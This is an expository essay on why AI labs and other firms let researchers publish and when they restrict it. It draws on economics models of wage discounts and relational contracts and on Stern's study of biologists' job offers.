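# Open publication at AI labs: how it attracts researchers and whether researchers can keep it in place

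## What openness at an AI lab consists of, and who decides it

Open publication at an AI lab means letting the company's researchers publish their papers, and often the software and trained models behind them. Universities expect their scientists to publish, but companies have less reason to allow it because rivals read the papers too. Even so, through the 2010s several large technology firms let their AI researchers publish much as professors do, and told recruits so. Some of those firms have since tightened their rules, which raises the question of how much say the researchers ever had.

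This history centres on four labs. In 2013 Facebook, now Meta, set up Facebook AI Research (FAIR), a group for fundamental research led by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun. Google DeepMind, which grew out of a London company that Google bought in 2014, builds the Gemini models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, makes the Claude models.

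### Papers, code, weights and speech

People who call a lab "open" may mean any of four things, and a lab can allow one without allowing another.

The oldest form of openness is publishing papers, which explain a method and report what happened when the researchers tried it. A lab's publication policy covers which papers staff may publish, when, and with whose approval. A lab can publish papers without releasing its models. Google DeepMind, for example, publishes many papers, but nobody outside Google can download Gemini.

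Labs also release code, the software researchers use to build and test their systems. Google released TensorFlow and Jax, two widely used toolkits for neural networks, and FAIR released PyTorch. Anyone can use all three for free, including direct competitors. Google gives away these tools but keeps its best models to itself.

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them, and enough hardware, can run, study or alter the model without asking its maker. A model has open weights if anyone may download them, whether or not the company also shares the training data and code. Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models in 2024 but not the text it had trained them on, so outsiders could use and adapt the models but could not rebuild them from scratch. People who use Gemini or Claude through a website send questions to the company's computers and receive answers,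 but they don't get the weights. A lab's decisions about code and weights make up its release policy, which can change independently of its publication policy.

A separate part of openness is whether employees may say in public what they think of their employer, its products and the dangers of the technology. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights closed, but in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads its team studying how to make AI systems do what people intend, said publicly that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that he did so weeks before a planned stock-market listing. The timing was very inconvenient, but one senior employee's post does not prove that every colleague could write the same.

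Google DeepMind's London staff publish papers, but when they joined, most of them signed a broad promise not to disparage the company, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Washington Post. It is unclear whether Google could enforce the promise. Google says that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and that it has changed the contracts of new hires, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported, but staff on the older contracts want theirs changed too. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already called on AI companies to let former staff raise concerns about risk in public, as Robson's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* (2024) reported.

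### The openness norm

The belief that results belong to everyone is much older than AI labs. Its standard description comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, whose *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) set out four rules of conduct that he took to bind scientists. He called one of them "communism", meaning common ownership of findings.

Merton reasoned that every discovery rests on the work of other scientists, past and present, so the community has a claim on it. The discoverer's only property right is recognition. Boyle's law carries Boyle's name, but neither he nor his heirs ever controlled who used it. Scientists can't be recognised for discoveries nobody has heard of, so the wish for esteem, as well as duty, pushes them to publish. Secrecy violates this norm, and Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century natural philosopher who left important discoveries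 unpublished. Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but still thought him "selfish and anti-social". Merton took this disapproval as a sign that secrecy broke a real rule, even when it served no ulterior motive.

Merton held that such rules bind scientists partly because they work and partly because scientists believe they are right. He inferred this from what scientists wrote about their calling and from their anger when others broke the rules. This is good evidence of what scientists professed, but weaker evidence of how often they shared their findings.

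Merton also wrote that common ownership of findings is incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he cited an 1897 American court ruling under which an inventor may withhold an invention from the public altogether. AI labs produce both findings and technology. A paper about a new training method resembles the findings covered by Merton's norm, while the weights of a commercial model look more like an inventor's property. Extending the norm to weights takes a further argument, usually that other people cannot check a result or build on it without the code and sometimes the model that produced it. Among AI researchers, the openness norm is therefore the belief that results, and often code and models, should be shared with everyone, though researchers probably agree most strongly about results.

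Ian Mitroff spent three and a half years following 42 prestigious scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks. In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he proposed that scientists also live by the opposite of each of Merton's norms, including secrecy, the opposite of common ownership.

Hong and Walsh (2008), in *For Money or Glory?*, compared surveys from 1966 and 1998 that asked American academics in experimental biology, mathematics and physics whether they felt safe discussing their current research with others doing similar work. The share who did not feel safe discussing it with all of them rose from 49% in 1966 to 72% in 1998, when it was 87% among experimental biologists. The best predictor of secrecy in the 1998 data was worry about being beaten to a result, and each step up the scale of worry was associated with about 2.2 times the odds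 of greater secrecy. Among commercial ties, industry funding was associated with more secrecy and collaborating with industry scientists with somewhat less, while applying for patents made no difference across the whole sample. The funding result lost statistical significance once Hong and Walsh filled in missing answers, so it deserves less weight than the finding on competition.

The question concerned unfinished work. Most people would say that a scientist who guards a project for a year and then publishes everything has kept the norm. A later survey of more than 7,000 researchers in nine disciplines, led by Jerry Thursby, found that about 67% of physical scientists shared results before final publication. Physics World reported that those who shared least were the most afraid that a competitor would get there first. But researchers also refuse requests for more than work in progress.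 *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows, found that 23% had asked other researchers for information, data, materials or programming and been refused.

### Why researchers want to publish

LeCun has made the fullest recent case for open publication from inside industry. He led FAIR in its early years, later served as Meta's chief AI scientist, and now chairs his own company. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, he gave several distinct reasons.

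One benefit of publishing is protection against self-deception. LeCun's slogan is "if an advance is not published, it's not research". He says he has watched ideas look better at every level as they rose through the hierarchy of industrial labs, because nobody had challenged or verified them. Outside reviewers are often harsh and sometimes wrong, but they have no stake in the project. Researchers also choose more careful methods from the start when they know that strangers will review their work. This is testimony from one man who spent years running an open lab. A company could get part of the benefit by paying a second team to reproduce the first team's work, but it would still lack independent reviewers.

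Publishing also gives researchers credit, in the form of papers and citations, that they can take from one employer to the next. Outsiders can't see an unpublished result. LeCun says that publishing helps managers too, because the long-term value of research is notoriously difficult for them to judge. They get some evidence of it when a paper wins a conference award, or when ten thousand programmers bookmark a piece of software that the company's own product teams had ignored.

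Finally, publication keeps researchers motivated. LeCun says an idea may take twenty years to reach a product and most never will, so a scientist whose only reward was product impact would have little to look forward to. He describes publishing and being cited as ways to "score something sooner".

LeCun places work on a spectrum from basic research to engineering, and accepts that a company that wants to keep its edge will stop publishing work near the product end. His reasons for openness are much stronger for papers and code than for the weights of a commercial model, because researchers seldom need to release weights to earn credit or satisfy reviewers. They have little to do with free speech. The DeepMind employees who object to their contracts make an argument that does not depend on his. They say the public has a right to know about a fast-moving technology, and often learns of possible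 harms only from the people who work on it.

### Principle or career benefit

Researchers may insist on publishing because they think results belong to everyone or because they need the citations. Hong and Walsh note that academic scientists share their work both to comply with the norm and to gain recognition, so sharing alone does not reveal the motive. The motive matters a great deal to a lab. If researchers value publication for their careers, the company can compensate them for losing it with money, titles or internal prizes, but a bonus does not make up for the loss if they hold openness as a principle.

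To distinguish researchers who want openness for their careers from those who want it on principle, one has to look at cases where the two motives would lead them to act differently. Suppose a lab lets its staff publish papers under their own names but withholds the code and weights needed to reproduce them. A principled researcher has grounds to object, while a career-minded one already has most of what he wanted. If the lab blocks a colleague's paper in an unrelated area, only someone who cares about the rule has much reason to fight the decision. Publishing failed experiments or helping strangers get old code running also suggests a principled motive, because such sharing earns little credit. Turning down a large raise that comes with a secrecy condition does too, though it is ambiguous for someone young, since a strong publication record may pay more later.

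Researchers' behaviour rarely shows whether they share their work out of principle or to advance their careers. In *“Open science” meets commercial realities*, a study based on interviews with Australian synthetic biologists, one scientist recalled that the university's commercialisation office wanted the research group to "say nothing" until a certain point in the patent process. The scientist said academics cannot do that, and some of those interviewed ignored or bypassed such offices. The same scientist also needed to publish and present the work, so a career motive would have produced the same defiance as a belief in openness.

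The surveys of academics suggest that most people have both motives. Scientists tend to endorse the sharing norm when asked, and they hide unfinished work when they fear losing credit for it. AI researchers are probably similar. If so, a lab that restricts publication will be able to pay some staff to accept the change but not others, and it will not know in advance who will accept.

### Who decides

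A university scientist can usually submit a paper without asking anyone. One of the Australian biologists said that a university's publication and patent rules pulled in opposite directions, and that the choice was "basically up to us". A company researcher has less say, because employment contracts normally give the employer the rights to work done on the job.

A researcher chooses, within limits, what to work on, writes the draft and argues for its release. Her manager and the head of the lab have the next say, and they set much of the daily atmosphere. LeCun describes his own approach at FAIR as hiring the best people, giving them the means to succeed, pointing them in a good direction and getting out of their way. After that, product managers ask whether the paper would help a competitor, and lawyers look for patentable inventions, confidential data and licensing problems. Lawyers also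 write the contracts that govern what researchers may say, and communications staff decide who may talk to the press.

The chief executive seldom reads the papers, but sets the priorities that the reviewers apply and can overrule the reviewers. A decision to release a model's weights is more likely to reach the chief executive than a decision to publish a paper, because the company would be giving away something it spent heavily to train and might have sold.

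A lab can become much less open without announcing a ban, by delaying papers or adding reviewers who can each block publication. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made its vetting stricter, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

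Lab heads also hold authority that others can take back. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, gave up the title of chief executive and became its chairman. Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quoted engineers who saw the change as a loss of independence, while a Google spokesperson said that the lab would keep separate leadership and its autonomy in research. Both descriptions may be accurate for now. But Google grants that autonomy, and researchers who joined because they trusted Hassabis on publication now depend on what Kavukcuoglu and Pichai allow.

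## Why a firm lets its scientists publish, and when it stops

Economists have studied what a firm gains and gives up by letting its researchers publish, and why the practice tends to end as research gets closer to making money. Most of their evidence comes from drug companies and manufacturers, so the numbers don't apply directly to AI labs, but much of the reasoning does.

### What the firm gains

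The most direct gain for the firm is that it can pay researchers less. Many researchers want to choose their own problems and publish the results, a preference economists call a taste for science, and they will accept lower pay for a job that lets them. The pay they give up is the wage discount.

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, modelled the part of this taste that concerns choosing how to work. In their model, a scientist accepts a basic wage, R, if she can always use the approach she prefers, but loses enjoyment worth z to her if she has to use the other one. Nobody knows beforehand which approach she will prefer. If α is the chance that she will prefer the one the firm wants, a firm that always chooses her approach must pay R + (1 − α)z, while a university that lets her choose can hire her for R. If R is $100,000,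 z is $200,000 and α is one half, the firm must pay $200,000 and the university $100,000.

In *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) model a scientist and a firm who negotiate over both her wage and how much she may publish. Her payoff is w + bd, where w is her wage, d is how much of the work she may disclose, and b is the value to her of the professional credit from each unit of disclosure. The two have equal bargaining power, so they split the benefit of that credit. All else equal, each extra dollar's worth lowers her wage by fifty cents. A measured wage discount may therefore understate how much researchers value publishing.

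Letting researchers publish also allows a firm to hire people it otherwise couldn't. Suppose a researcher would want at least $600,000 a year to join a lab where she couldn't publish, but would accept $150,000 less at one where she could. A lab that pays at most $500,000 can hire her only if it lets her publish.

Publishing may also give a firm access to outside science. The economist Nathan Rosenberg described a firm's own basic research as a "ticket of admission" to academic knowledge, since people who do research and discuss it openly can follow others' work and reach the frontier sooner. Gans and colleagues leave this benefit out of their model, citing evidence that firms which let scientists take part in open science pay them less. If publishing made scientists much more productive, firms would presumably pay them more. The lower pay suggests that the taste for science is the larger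 effect, though both could matter.

Firms also hope that papers will impress customers, investors and regulators. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, noted that if this were the main benefit, a firm's market value should rise when other companies cite its papers. They found that it fell when the citing companies were competitors.

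### What publication costs

A spillover is the benefit rivals get from what a firm publishes or releases. Gans and colleagues model it as a risk of imitation. In their model, a firm earns less than half as much if an imitator enters its market, and disclosure raises the chance of entry. Suppose a firm would earn $1 billion alone and $400 million with a competitor, and that publishing a method raises the chance of entry by five percentage points. The expected cost is 5% of $600 million, or $30 million. The scientists publishing the method would have to accept much lower salaries to offset that.

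A firm loses less by publishing work that it can patent. A patent already discloses part of the invention, so a paper on the same work reveals less that is new, and the patent may block the imitators whom the paper would have helped. This could explain why drug companies, which have strong patents, publish so much. Between 1985 and 1997, scientists at Merck published more than 10,000 papers, while those at the chipmaker Intel published 665. Gans and colleagues concluded in 2013 that stronger patent rights were likely to make firms more open, but in the 2017 journal version of *Contracting over the disclosure of scientific knowledge* they softened this to "might". The patent protection available to AI labs is probably closer to Intel's than to Merck's, because a rival can use a published training method inside its own data centres, where the patent holder has little chance of noticing.

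Arora and colleagues have the best estimates of how spillovers affect firms' behaviour. They collected 800,000 papers by listed American companies from 1980 to 2015 and identified the patents that cited them. They counted a citation in the company's own patents as internal use and a citation in a rival's patents as a spillover, giving more weight to rivals that sold in the same markets. Firms published more when their own inventors used the science and less when rivals did. A doubling of citations in rivals' patents went with roughly 5% fewer papers.

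That comparison probably understates the effect, because a promising field attracts both more research and more citations. To correct for this, Arora and colleagues used differences in state tax credits, which change how much rivals invent for reasons unrelated to the science. This method raised the estimated fall in papers to about 10%. It also showed that about two citations from a firm's own patents offset the market value lost through three citations from rivals. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect. Their sample contains only manufacturing firms, so it is weaker evidence about internet companies.

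Publishing has also become less worthwhile for firms. The American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021) reports that in 1990 a company's own patents were about as likely as rivals' patents to cite its science, but by 2015 rivals' patents were twice as likely to cite it. If two internal citations make up for three rival ones, a firm came out ahead when the numbers were equal and behind once rivals cited it twice as often. This calculation is rough because it applies a 35-year average to the end of the period.

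A rival who reads a paper also learns who can make the method work and who knows the details the paper leaves out. Researchers can take the credit for their papers to another employer, so part of the wage discount is temporary. A young researcher accepts lower pay, builds a publication record, and then gets an outside offer that the firm must match to keep her.

### Why firms tighten control as the money gets closer

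Aghion and colleagues explain why a firm might give its scientists freedom for years and then take it away. They imagine a drug worth $10 billion that needs ten successful stages of research. After the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will succeed, so success at the first stage is worth about $10 million. If each scientist accepts $100,000 less in exchange for freedom, the saving is significant at that stage, and it may be worth letting some of them work on other things. At the last stage, the payoff is so large that salaries hardly matter, and the owner wants everyone working on the drug.

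In a more realistic version of the model, a manager has the formal right to give orders but must spend time learning enough about a project to use it. Until then the scientists have what the economists call real authority. Companies such as 3M and Google, which reportedly let some employees spend a day a week on their own ideas, fit this description. The chance that the manager overrules the scientists rises in proportion to the value of success, up to the point where he always does.

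The model is about the choice of research strategy, so applying it to publication is an extrapolation, but the same logic should hold. Executives who used to leave pre-publication review to the research group have a reason to read a paper themselves once its method could decide whether the next product succeeds, even if their views on openness haven't changed.

In the model, scientists foresee this and ask for higher pay as control tightens. But the firm sets the wage before the manager decides how closely to watch them, so it can offer the lower salary they would accept in exchange for freedom and then interfere more than they expected. Aghion and colleagues call this a commitment problem and think universities exist partly to solve it, because a dean whose pay does not depend on profits has little reason to interfere. A company lab has to find another way to convince recruits that it will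 leave them free.

### A promise that no court enforces

A firm usually lets its scientists publish under a relational contract, a promise it keeps only while breaking it would do the firm more harm than good. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines such contracts as informal agreements sustained by the value of the future relationship. A formal contract has to spell out its terms in advance so that a court can check them afterwards. "We will let you publish unless it would really hurt us" is hard to write in that form, although a researcher and her manager may both know when the firm has broken it.

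Their main example is a bonus. An employer promises to pay b for good work, but no court can enforce the promise. If he refuses to pay, he keeps b today, but the employee never trusts him again. He pays only if b is no larger than the present value of what he would lose, which is the yearly gain from being trusted divided by the interest rate.

One can treat openness in the same way. Let B be what a lab gains each year from its promise to let researchers publish, mainly through lower pay, and C what it loses each year through spillovers, minus anything useful it gets back from outsiders. Let r be the yearly interest rate. Suppose researchers accept lower pay only as long as the lab has never broken its promise.

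A firm that keeps the promise gets B − C every year. If it breaks the promise this year, it still collects B, because it has already set this year's salaries, and it avoids C. From next year it pays full wages and publishes nothing, so it has neither the gain nor the cost. Breaking the promise therefore brings in an extra C once and loses B − C in every later year. A yearly sum of B − C that starts next year and continues forever is worth (B − C)/r today, so the firm keeps its word only if

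C ≤ (B − C)/r.

Multiplying both sides by r and moving the C terms together gives C(1 + r) ≤ B, or

C ≤ B/(1 + r).

This condition is slightly stricter than C ≤ B, the condition for openness to at least break even. When C lies between B/(1 + r) and B, the firm would gain by being open every year, but researchers can't believe a promise of openness because the firm would always gain more by breaking it now.

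Suppose, for illustration, that 500 researchers could each earn $500,000 at a lab that bans publication, but accept 25% less in order to publish. That discount is close to the one the economist Scott Stern measured among biologists. Each researcher gives up $125,000, so the firm's saving, B, is $62.5 million a year. At an interest rate of 10%, the promise fails once C passes $62.5 million divided by 1.1, or about $57 million. That is less than 0.6% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion of AI services a year. The salary saving can support openness in a research group with no product, but it is small compared with the sales of a successful product.

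The promise is even weaker if the firm expects the relationship to end. In the work of Baker and colleagues, the mathematics is the same whether the relationship continues forever or ends at a random date. Suppose executives think there is a 30% chance each year that the race for better models will end and the lab will no longer need these researchers. The future then counts for less, and the limit in the example drops from $57 million to about $40 million. An executive who believes the race will be decided within two years has little use for a good reputation after that.

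The limit in the example also depends on whether researchers hold a grudge forever. If they would trust the firm again after three years without the discount, the limit falls to about $45 million. A firm can more easily repair a broken promise if researchers forgive, but it also loses less money by breaking one. Meta returned to open weights in October 2026 after turning to closed models, so its case may show how much researchers forgive.

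The model treats openness as all or nothing, but a lab can hold back the one paper in twenty that would help competitors most and publish the rest, which may remove most of C and leave most of B. B and C also depend on what is released. Releasing the weights of a leading model may add far more to C than publishing a paper about it, and it adds little to researchers' professional credit, so firms will probably stop releasing weights first and stop publishing papers on basic questions last.

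Small restrictions are also harder to punish. Baker and colleagues stress that both sides must observe whether a party has kept its word, and that a clear understanding of the agreement often matters too. If a lab delays a paper for six months, some staff will think it has broken its promise and others will think the delay was sensible. A firm that never said exactly what it was promising can tighten its rules a little each year without ever giving all its staff a reason to leave at the same time.

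Baker and colleagues also say it is managers' job to form, explain and change these agreements. But where executives can overrule the head of a lab, the decision depends on the executives' estimates of B, C and r.

### When the firm cannot replace those who leave

So far the firm's only punishment is a larger salary bill. But some researchers may leave, and the firm may find nobody as good. Let Q be the yearly value it loses this way, on top of the lost wage discount. Breaking the promise now costs B − C + Q in every later year, and the same steps as before give

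C ≤ (B + Q)/(1 + r).

Suppose that 50 of the 500 researchers leave, and that each was worth $5 million a year more to the firm than the best available replacement. Q is then $250 million, and the firm keeps its promise until C reaches about $284 million, five times the earlier limit. Researchers get most of their power from Q. Fifty people whom the firm can't do without, and who would really leave, have more influence on it than 500 who each accept somewhat lower pay.

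Q depends heavily on how long the gap lasts. If the firm can find equally good people after two years, the limit in the example falls from $284 million to about $96 million. Having many more able graduates to hire would also lower the limit, as would software or anything else that lets the remaining staff do the leavers' work. The loss would be larger if the leavers joined a direct competitor and took their knowledge with them.

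B already includes the cost of compensating researchers who wanted to publish to advance their careers. Q comes mainly from researchers who believe in openness on principle and would leave despite any raise the firm could afford.

*Violations of Principle* (2003), by Jeffery Thompson and Stuart Bunderson, considers what happens when an employer breaks a promise of this sort. Researchers on employment had mostly studied promises about pay and job security, or about loyalty and personal support. Thompson and Bunderson argued that some employees also work in exchange for the employer's support of a cause. Such employees can feel betrayed when the employer abandons the cause, even if it has treated them well, because the promise was not only about them. They may respond by dissenting on principle, whereas an underpaid employee might just do less work.

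This paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how many AI researchers would react that way. If it is right, an ordinary retention bonus may work badly on the people it is meant to keep, because it offers them money for something they had not thought was for sale. A researcher who believes in open science may also stay at a lab that is becoming less open, in order to defend the openness that remains, and in that case the firm loses nothing.

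### Four ways to hold a firm to openness

Researchers can try to make openness a condition of their employment, gain a say in what the firm releases, argue for it internally, or threaten to leave.

Researchers have the most choice before they sign, when a sought-after candidate may have several offers. Employers sometimes grant unusual rights at this point. Gans and colleagues cite Twitter, which in 2012 gave its engineers lasting control over how the company could use patents on their inventions, including a commitment not to use them for patent trolling. That was a fairly clear rule about a legal document, but a right to publish needs exceptions for customer data, security and trade secrets, and a firm that wants to block a paper can usually find one that fits. It can also move the researcher to a product team, or offer worse terms to the next group of recruits. Even if the researcher won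 in court, she might get damages but not publication.

Giving researchers a share in the release decision avoids some of this, because nobody has to define every exception in advance. Researchers might sit on the committee that approves papers, or their consent might be required before the firm closes a project that began as open. This works only if executives cannot overrule or dissolve the committee. Most researchers who seem to have such a share have only the real authority that Aghion and colleagues describe, which lasts until someone senior takes an interest in the decision. A researcher with several million dollars of company stock may also vote for secrecy herself, because she loses money when a rival copies a published method.

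The other two ways come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which the economist Albert Hirschman described how members of an organisation respond when it gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Voice can be anything from a private word with the head of the lab to a public petition. It works when leaders don't know how much people care, or when ignoring them would be embarrassing. It does little when leaders already understand the objection and have decided that secrecy is worth the complaints. Contracts that stop staff from criticising the company weaken voice further.

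Hirschman saw that the threat of exit makes complaints more persuasive, but actual exit can remove the people most likely to complain, because those who care most about quality are often the first to leave. He had noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks. Customers who might have complained switched to trucks, and public money covered the railways' losses. Similarly, a lab inside a company with huge advertising profits can lose its most committed advocates of openness, hear fewer complaints afterwards, and pay for the damage out of other income.

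Threatening to leave doesn't work when the firm can replace the researchers or doesn't believe they will go. Leaving may mean giving up unvested stock, as well as colleagues and computing power that few other places have. If the other leading labs have also stopped publishing, a researcher who wants to publish may have to choose between a university with far less hardware and a new company that might not last. The threat is strongest when many researchers can leave together for an employer that still publishes, because a group is harder to replace than the same number of people leaving one at a time over several years.

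Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) is more hopeful about what researchers can do. He looked at six years of campaigns by people working in AI, including the 2018 protest at Google against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter, some resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. Belfield attributed the campaigns' successes to a strong shared culture and to high bargaining power, since employers were competing for scarce talent. He warned that neither was certain to last.

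His explanation agrees well with the model, because scarce talent means a high Q and a shared culture makes people more likely to act together. But Maven was an easier case than openness. Google could drop one contract at modest cost to the rest of its business, while publishing its best methods may cost a lab money every year. Staff who can stop a project worth little to the company may not be able to make it give up an advantage in its main market.

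### Did open labs depend on market dominance?

Researchers need none of these methods if openness does the firm little harm. LeCun has observed that the open industrial labs of the past, such as Bell Labs and those of IBM and Xerox, belonged to companies that dominated their markets. A firm has little to lose from competitors reading its papers if they cannot take its customers.

Bell Labs fits LeCun's claim best. Its parent, AT&T, had a regulated monopoly of most American telephone service, so a competitor who learned from its papers could not easily start a rival network. William Shockley's work there led to a patent on the solid-state transistor, and he published the theory behind it. The government broke up AT&T's monopoly in 1984, and Bell Labs went to a separate company, Lucent, in 1996. The order of events supports LeCun's claim, but AT&T also had a legal reason to share, because a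 1956 antitrust settlement required it to license its existing patents without charge.

Xerox dominated photocopying, but its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) became famous for computing, where Xerox had no such position. Arora and colleagues report that PARC's discoveries often spilled over to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. The laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business, covered the lab's costs for a time. Xerox made PARC a separate company in 2002. Its dominance in copiers may have funded PARC, but it did not help Xerox keep the value of the lab's ideas about computers.

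Dominance can also be a reason for secrecy. In the model of Gans and colleagues, a monopolist has more to lose from an imitator than a firm that already has competitors, and plenty of powerful companies, such as Apple, have been secretive. Publishing does a dominant firm little harm only if its position is secure, meaning that a rival could read everything and still not enter the market. Merck could publish thousands of papers without dominating the whole drug industry because a patent on each drug gave it similar protection.

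The wider history of corporate science is compatible with LeCun's view. Research fell from more than 31% of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to about 20% in 2008, and stayed near that level afterwards. DuPont closed its central research laboratory in 2016. Arora and colleagues think growing spillovers to rivals may be part of the reason, which is roughly what one would expect if large firms had become less secure. But their data measure who used the science and do not directly test whether a firm's loss of dominance made it close its lab.

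Changes in universities may also explain the rise and decline of corporate research. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues) argues that company labs arose in the 1920s because American universities were behind the world frontier. Firms that needed science had to do it themselves, even though rivals could benefit from much of it. Corporate research may have declined later because universities caught up. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that inventions from universities and public institutes replace corporate ones and reduce companies' demand for their own research, perhaps because start-ups bring the university inventions to market.

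This second account explains why a company has a research lab, while LeCun's explains why it lets the lab publish. Both may apply to AI. Few universities can afford to train the largest models, so companies have to do that research themselves, much as they did in the 1920s. Whether they publish it depends on what rivals can do with it. Google could publish its work on language models with fairly little harm to its business while nobody was using such models to compete with its search engine. After chatbots began competing with search, publishing similar papers became much more harmful to Google.

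## What job offers and surveys show about scientists' preferences

The amount a lab saves on salaries by letting researchers publish depends on how much they want to publish. Economists have tried to measure this preference by comparing salaries in real job offers and by asking young scientists what pay they would accept. Almost all of these studies are about biologists and other scientists outside AI.

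### Several offers to the same person

Comparing salaries at firms that allow publishing with salaries at firms that don't is an unreliable way to measure the wage discount, because the two sets of firms hire different people. Suppose an excellent biologist could earn $100,000 at a secretive firm or $80,000 at an open one, and a weaker biologist could earn $60,000 or $48,000. Each would give up 20% of their salary to publish. If the excellent biologist takes the open job and the weaker one takes the secretive job, an economist who sees only their salaries will conclude that scientists who may publish earn $20,000 more.

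*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) gets around this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. Biologists looking for a first permanent job often receive several offers before they accept one. The person's ability is the same for every offer, so it can't explain the differences between them.

Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists at four American research institutions, at two job fairs and on a website where they posted résumés. He collected data on 223 offers to 107 people. After dropping jobs outside research and people with only one offer, he was left with 166 offers to 66 biologists, most of them postdoctoral researchers. Companies made 68 of the offers, and most of the rest came from medical centres and universities. For each offer, he asked the biologists, "Do you have permission to publish scientific results in refereed journals?"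 He also asked whether the job would let them continue their current research, and how strongly the employer encouraged publishing, on a scale from 1 to 5.

His basic equation was

ln(salary) = aᵢ + θS + controls,

where S is 1 if the offer allows publishing and 0 if it does not. The term aᵢ is a separate constant for each biologist, called a researcher fixed effect. It absorbs whatever makes all of one person's offers high or low, so θ reflects only the differences between offers to the same person.

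Without the fixed effects, θ was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. With them, it was −0.27, or a salary about 24% lower, a discount Stern gave as 25%. Stern stressed that the whole result depends on the fixed effects. Without them, differences in ability hid a gap of roughly 30% of the average salary.

The discount may understate the taste for science, because a scientist who is allowed to publish may also receive part of the value that openness adds. In Stern's model, permission to publish changes her pay by γ(φβ − α), where γ is her ability, α is the strength of her taste for science, β is the firm's productivity gain from taking part in open science, and φ is the share of that gain she can bargain for. Her pay falls only if α is larger than φβ. If her taste is worth 30% of her pay, and openness adds value equal to 20% of her pay, half of which goes to her, the measured discount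 will be 30% minus 10%, or 20%.

### How firm the 25% figure is

The discount shrank as Stern took more differences between the jobs into account. The percentages below convert his coefficients into differences in salary.

| Comparison | θ | Standard error | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed effects | +0.03 | 0.18 | none |
| Fixed effects | −0.27 | 0.11 | 24% |
| Also promotion prospects, bonus and stock options | −0.24 | 0.10 | 21% |
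| Also type of employer | −0.18 | 0.10 | 16% |
| The same, without academic jobs | −0.14 | 0.08 | 13% |

The result in the last row is the most relevant to a company lab, but it is only marginally significant. At 13%, the previous section's imaginary lab of 500 researchers would save $32.5 million a year, about half of what it would save at 25%.

The 25% figure also comes from a handful of biologists. Stern knew the publishing rule for 116 offers, and 91% of those allowed publishing, so about ten did not. With fixed effects for each biologist, only those who held both kinds of offer contribute to the estimate of θ.

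It is also unclear how much of the discount is due to publishing. When Stern put several features of the jobs into one equation, permission to publish had a coefficient of −0.06, with a standard error of 0.11. The right to continue one's own research had a coefficient of −0.17 and was clearly significant. Stern could not separate permission to publish from encouragement to publish, because jobs tended to offer both. But scientists who seem to accept lower pay in order to publish may be accepting some of it in order to choose their own problems. Consistent with this, only 16 of the 53 biologists who ranked their offers put the best-paid job first for freedom to choose projects. A lab that blocks papers but lets its researchers choose their problems might therefore keep a good part of its discount.

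The abstract of the 2004 journal version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* left out the 25% and reported only a negative relationship between openness and wages, which still depended on the fixed effects. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes for economics students at MIT, gives the published coefficient as −0.19 and interprets it as a wage discount of about 20%, close to the 1999 figure with full controls.

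In the published paper, Stern also checked whether firms had made some offers less seriously than others, which could have distorted the comparison. Accepted and rejected offers looked similar, as did candidates with one offer and candidates with several, although Williams thought Stern could have done more with the second comparison. She also pointed out that nothing in the paper rules out a career motive. Stern partly addressed this with the rankings, in which biologists still traded money against research quality and freedom after he allowed for how much each job would help their careers. He had too few usable answers to run the same test on publishing.

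So the discount is probably real for these biologists and probably below 25% at companies. The 25% figure is much less certain than its frequent use suggests.

### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

Stern's model assumed that scientists differ in talent but share the same tastes. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach, who study scientific careers, tested this assumption by surveying junior scientists who were about to look for work. The survey let them see the whole range of preferences, whereas Stern could see only what firms offered.

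They explained their method in an early paper on 1,400 life scientists, Roach and Sauermann (2011), in *The Price of Silence*. They described research jobs at companies that differed in how much they let scientists publish and were alike in everything else. For each job, the scientist gave the lowest salary she would accept. The price of publishing is the difference:

price = lowest salary without publishing − lowest salary with publishing.

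Someone who would take $90,000 at an open firm but would need $110,000 at a closed one puts a price of $20,000 on openness, and that price is zero if the two figures are the same.

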